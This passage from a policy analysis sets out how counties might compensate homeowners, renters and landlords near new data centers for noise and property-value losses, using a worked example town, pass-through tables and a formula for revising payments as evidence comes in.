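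Payments can also aim to give neighbors a share of the project's gains. If payments only cover neighbors' losses, the developer, its customers and the rest of the county keep all the gains. A landowner can hold out for part of the profit before selling the site, but the people next door can't refuse the noise. Sharing the gains gives them some of what they might have negotiated if they could refuse, and they don't have to prove a loss to receive it.

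However, everyone in the county can claim a share of the gains, and the people nearest the site are easily outvoted. Third Way's *No Free Ride* reports that Quincy, Washington, used data center tax revenue to help lower property taxes, replace a hospital and upgrade the high school. The hospital serves families five miles away as well as those beside the cooling fans.

The case for favoring the poorest is that a dollar matters more to someone with little money. A tenant who would pay only $20 a month for quiet may sleep as badly as an owner who would pay $200. Payments based on property values also miss many poor households because few own their homes, as Sullivan found in Los Angeles.

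Critics can reply that a poor household that hears no noise might then get more than a middle-income household that has lost $28,800, and that taxes and benefits are a better way to reduce poverty. The form of payment can also exclude some of the poor households it is meant to help. The City of De Soto's *Property Tax Relief Program*, in Kansas, refunds up to $500 of city property tax to residents who meet income limits. Jackson reports in *Panasonic development fees finance property tax relief program for disabled veterans, seniors* that an industrial plant's development fees fund the program. Tenants don't pay property tax directly, so the refund goes to homeowners.

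A county can combine these aims by compensating losses first, then spending any further money on shared services or poorer residents. This order makes sense because a household that bears a loss has a claim whatever its income. Compensation for losses is also the only one of these standards that sets a definite amount for each household, so it is useful for checking the payments.

### The losses in one town

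Suppose 1,000 homes stand within a mile of a new data center, 600 occupied by their owners and 400 by tenants. Each home is worth $400,000 and rents for $20,000 a year. Prices fall by 7.2%, the loss that Schlauch and Greenhill found within a mile of large data centers. At a 5% discount rate, the nuisance costs $1,440 a year per home.

Each owner-occupier loses $28,800, or $17.28 million in total. The split between tenants and landlords depends on rent pass-through:

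| Rent pass-through | Each renter's yearly loss | All renters' losses, as a lump sum | All landlords' losses | Total, with owner-occupiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,440 | $11.52 million | $0 | $28.8 million |
| 50% | $720 | $5.76 million | $5.76 million | $28.8 million |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $11.52 million | $28.8 million |

The estimate of landlords' losses assumes that investors price rented homes based on their rents. A landlord who sells to an owner-occupier might have to accept the full 7.2% discount even if the rent hasn't changed.

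The total is $1.44 million a year in every row, so a county can work out how much the developer owes without knowing pass-through. It needs pass-through only to divide the money between tenants and landlords. The total is about 7% of the $20 million property tax bill in the earlier example of a tax exemption.

### Setting the area, date and recipients

A one-mile limit on payments would leave out most of the loss if prices also fall farther away. If homes are evenly spaced, another 8,000 would be between one and three miles from the site. Schlauch and Greenhill's estimates imply that those homes lose about 2.5% each, or $79 million in total. That figure is less certain than the one for the nearest mile.

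A single boundary is also unfair to people just outside it, because one owner could receive $28,800 while the owner across the street gets nothing. A sliding scale avoids this by paying less in each band farther from the equipment. Owners beyond the last band should still be able to file a claim, since about half of Denmark's successful claims came from outside its free-claim zone.

Payments for lost property value should go to whoever owned the home just before the project became public, since that person bears the loss even after selling. A county should choose this date carefully because developers often negotiate in private. *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that a commissioner in Osage County, Oklahoma, refused to sign nondisclosure agreements about a Google project despite pressure from the company. If rumors moved prices before the announcement, a county should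 use an earlier date.

The county needs a separate list of renters, which it can build from leases and utility accounts. The list should use the same date, so that a landlord can't remove a tenant after the announcement and claim the tenant's payment.

Some renters lose more from construction than from noise, and many of them live outside any noise boundary. In the summer of 2026, about 2,600 workers were in Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100 people, to build a data center. Hoplamazian reports that residents were saving money on energy bills, but that some rents had doubled and families had left.

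If rents in the example town rose by 14% during construction, the 400 tenants near the site would together pay $1.12 million more a year, nearly four times what the noise costs them at 50% pass-through. A developer could prevent much of this increase by housing its workers. The company behind the Ellendale site is helping to finance new homes there.

### Testing each kind of payment

The table compares how each instrument would affect one home in the example town at 50% pass-through, before rents respond to the payment. An owner-occupier there loses $1,440 a year, while the renter and the landlord of a rented home lose $720 each.

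| Instrument | Owner-occupier | Renter | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price guarantee | Covers the price loss on a sale, pays nothing otherwise | Short by $720 | Covers the price loss on a sale, pays nothing otherwise |
| Property-tax cut of $1,440 | Whole | Short by $720 | Overpaid by $720 |
| $1,440 to each household | Whole | Overpaid by $720 | Short by $720 |
| Bill credit of $1,440, tenant pays the bill | Whole | Overpaid by $720 | Short by $720 |
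| Bill credit of $1,440, landlord pays the bill | Whole | Short by $720 | Overpaid by $720 |
| Community fund of $1.44 million a year, used equally by 10,000 households | Short by $1,296 | Short by $576 | Short by $720 |
| Cutting noise by 10 decibels | Recovers 24% to 40% of the loss | Recovers 24% to 40% | Recovers 24% to 40% |

A **price guarantee** suits an owner who wants to leave. If 4% of homes sell each year, a five-year guarantee would pay about 120 of the 600 owner-occupiers a total of about $3.5 million, out of the $17.28 million that all 600 lose.

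Since the developer makes up any shortfall, the seller has little reason to hold out for a better offer. The scheme therefore needs a minimum sale price, set by an independent appraiser.

A property-tax cut of $1,440 per home gives owner-occupiers the right amount, but it gives landlords twice what they lost and tenants nothing. A landlord has no reason to lower the rent when the tax falls, because the cut doesn't change what the home is worth to tenants. If the county shared the same $1.44 million among 60,000 homes, each would get only $24.

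**Equal household payments.** Paying $1,440 to every occupant errs in the opposite direction, overpaying renters by $720 and leaving landlords uncompensated. The same payment would be correct at 0% pass-through, when rents haven't moved, but would overpay renters by the full $1,440 at 100%.

Equal payments across a whole town are even less accurate. NorthPoint Development proposed giving $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a data center there. *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households* (Tyson, 2026) reports that the offer covers 4,500 households and that many residents reject it over noise, property values and mistrust. The offer is part of a larger package that limits the payments to "eligible" households, according to *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* (The Sunday Dispatch,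 2026).

If all 4,500 qualify, the checks would cost $45 million, more than the $28.8 million lost within a mile in the example town. But by that town's figures, an owner-occupier next to the site would get $10,000 for a $28,800 loss. A renter who stayed for three years would get the same amount for a loss of about $2,000, and a household that never hears the hum would also get $10,000.

**Bill credit.** The data center company Digital Realty has offered every household in De Soto up to $1,000 a year in property-tax and utility credits for 10 years, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Data center company plans up to $1,000 a year* (2026). Ten years of the full credit is worth about $7,700 today. CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* describes the offer as an attempt to win over the community.

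The company based the $20 million total on population estimates rather than a measured loss. The city's study of its noise rules isn't due until March 2027. The company and the city haven't settled the details, including what a tenant gets when the landlord pays both the property tax and the utility bill.

A credit for noise should be a flat amount. If it took 14.4 cents off each kilowatt-hour, a household using 7,000 kWh a year would get $1,008 and one using 14,000 kWh would get $2,016 for the same noise. A credit per kilowatt-hour is better suited to a rise in electricity rates, because that loss grows with use. It would have to cover the whole utility territory, as the higher rates do.

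If a community fund of $1.44 million a year benefits 10,000 households equally, each gets $144, a tenth of what an owner-occupier near the site has lost. A fund is more useful for things neighbors share, such as soundproofing for a school.

*Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of ten agreements between local governments and data center developers, recommends considering nearby property losses when deciding how large a fund should be. The review also shows that a fund can be much smaller than a tax break. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will pay $18 million into a fund over the life of the project and receive an estimated $529 million in tax rebates, so it will pay about 3 cents into the fund for each dollar of rebate.

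The list of projects may also change. In Frederick County, Maryland, a developer will contribute more than $110 million for projects such as school renovations and parks, but the county can move the money among them without the developer's consent. This flexibility helps if local needs change, but it leaves the nearest residents with no guarantee of a particular benefit.

**Cutting noise at the source.** Quieter equipment helps each person in proportion to their loss. Suppose the operator lowers the noise by 10 decibels, about what Amazon achieved by refitting its fans near Great Oak. In the earlier noise example, the average price loss from noise within a mile would fall from 2.2–3.6% to 0.4–0.7%. Across the 1,000 homes, that reduction is worth $6.9 million to $11.5 million. If the refit costs less, the developer should do it before paying anyone for the remaining loss.

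Reducing the noise helps neighbors even if no one knows the pass-through. As the noise falls, rents recover, and both tenants and landlords get back part of what they lost. People who move in later also benefit. Owners who have already sold at a discount do not, which is a reason to require quiet equipment before construction starts.

Only five of the ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed mention noise. The agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, covers noise in detail but sets no decibel limit. Digital Realty plans to position equipment to reduce noise, add barriers, and commission sound studies before and after construction, according to the Johnson County Post's *De Soto could get a second data center* (2026). Barriers are less effective against low tones, so the choice of fans matters more for those.

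### When the payment ends up in the rent

A landlord can capture a payment that goes to whoever lives at an address. If every future tenant will receive *s* dollars a year, tenants will pay more for the home than they would without the payment. Writing *p* for rent pass-through and assuming that rents respond to the payment just as they do to the noise,

**fall in rent = p × (v − s)**

Without a payment, the rent in the example falls by $720 at 50% pass-through. A payment of $1,000 leaves $440 of the nuisance uncovered, so the rent falls by only $220. The landlord therefore collects $500 more in rent, which is half of the payment. At 100% pass-through, the landlord would collect the full $1,000.

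That can be fair if the aim is to fully compensate the people who lose. A payment of the full $1,440 makes up for the hum, so the tenant can keep paying the original $20,000 in rent without being worse off. This holds at any pass-through, so the overpayment to renters in the table disappears as leases renew. House prices also recover, because a buyer gets the right to live there and collect the payment. Quentel's transfers use this effect to keep each neighborhood as attractive relative to others as it was before the turbines.

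However, the payment has to last as long as the noise. Paying $1,440 a year for ten years would leave more than 60% of an owner's $28,800 loss uncovered. New tenants also have to know about the payment. In Denmark, payments for about half of the eligible homes near wind farms were never collected. Much of the money also goes to landlords, which is a serious problem if the aim is to help the poorest.

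An address payment can also attract builders, who may put up new homes next to the data center and charge more for them because they come with the payment. The county can prevent this by paying only for homes that existed at the announcement.

Landlords can't capture payments made only to people who lived nearby when the data center was announced, because the next tenant can't claim them. In the example, the market rent settles at $19,280, and a payment of $720 a year fully compensates a renter. The county then pays landlords separately for the lower rent. Tenants must be able to keep the payment if they move. Otherwise, a landlord could raise the rent, knowing that tenants who left would lose the money.

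The drawback is that later arrivals get nothing. If the 400 original renter households each stay for three years, together they lose about $0.8 million in today's money. The other $5 million of renters' losses falls on later tenants, assuming they mind the noise as much.

Many future tenants will mind the noise less than current residents do, because people who dislike noise and have a choice will rent elsewhere. But a family with a housing voucher may have to take whatever home is available, and a child who grows up beside the data center never chose to live there. Someone who visits on a quiet day may rent without knowing about the hum. Requiring landlords to disclose the noise would help renters who don't know about it, and quieter equipment would help everyone living nearby.

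The county needs to choose between these approaches for owners as well. If it pays today's owner for the lost value and also promises a permanent payment to every future occupant, the promise will raise the home's price, so the county would compensate the owner twice for part of the loss.

### Revising payments as evidence comes in

No one will know the true loss when the first payment is due, so a county can start with provisional amounts and publish the rules for changing them. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* cites a Sabin Center for Climate Change Law guide for clean energy projects that includes hazard monitoring alongside direct payments and community funds.

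Adding to a payment is easier than asking a household to return money. The county could therefore pay $1,000 a year per home at first and have the developer put the other $440 in a reserve. If the review supports the higher figure, households would receive the difference with interest; otherwise, the developer would get the reserve back.

Sound readings can change the payment soonest, because meters give useful results within weeks of the data center's opening. Suppose the county expected 48 dBA at the house 2,000 feet away but measures 53 dBA. If each decibel lowers the house's price by 0.8%, the noise part of the yearly payment would rise from about $910 to about $1,580. The county should hire someone other than the operator to measure continuously, since an operator could slow its fans on a test day.

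Sale prices take longer. At 4% a year, the 1,000 homes would produce only 200 sales in five years, far too few for a reliable local estimate. The county should combine them with the results of larger studies, giving more weight to the more precise figure:

**updated loss = w × earlier estimate + (1 − w) × local estimate**

**w = (local standard error)² / [(local standard error)² + (earlier standard error)²]**

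A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. Suppose the earlier estimate is a loss of 7.2% with a standard error of two percentage points, and the estimate from local sales is a loss of 3% with a standard error of four points. Then w is 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8, and the updated loss is 6.4%. The yearly payment falls from $1,440 to about $1,270, whereas relying on local sales alone would have cut it to $600.

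The county can use rents to decide how to divide the money between renters and landlords. It can require landlords who want compensation to submit leases from before and after the announcement, which would also give researchers data they usually lack. If the leases show 75% pass-through instead of 50%, each renter's payment falls from $720 to $360, each landlord's rises from $720 to $1,080, and the developer's total stays the same.

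Payments can also distort the house prices used to measure the loss. If buyers expect every future occupant to get $1,000 a year, the price of the example house falls by only $8,800. A reviewer might conclude that the county had overestimated the loss and recommend lower payments, which would push the price down again. To avoid this, the reviewer should add back the value of the expected payments. At a 5% discount rate, $1,000 a year is worth $20,000, and adding the $8,800 gives the original loss of $28,800.

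For owners, the county could combine a yearly payment with a price guarantee on the first sale. An owner who sells in year two would get the full price gap at that time, while one who stays until year nine would get a payment for each year of noise and then whatever gap remains. If prices recover as they did near American wind farms, the guarantee would cost the developer less on later sales without hurting the people who had to sell early.

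These promises need a binding contract and funding. Hoplamazian reports that informal donations from developers aren't always enforceable, and that anti-bribery laws make it hard for local governments to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approval. Binding agreements are legally safer for officials when the benefits are connected to a project's potential harms. That is a reason to set payments with a formula based on measured losses rather than make them depend on a vote.

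A company could also go bankrupt or sell the site before it has paid, so the contract should bind any later owner. In Lancaster, the developers secured their $20 million contribution with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if they don't. For the example town, a letter covering the full loss within a mile would start at $28.8 million, and the county could reduce it as the developer pays.
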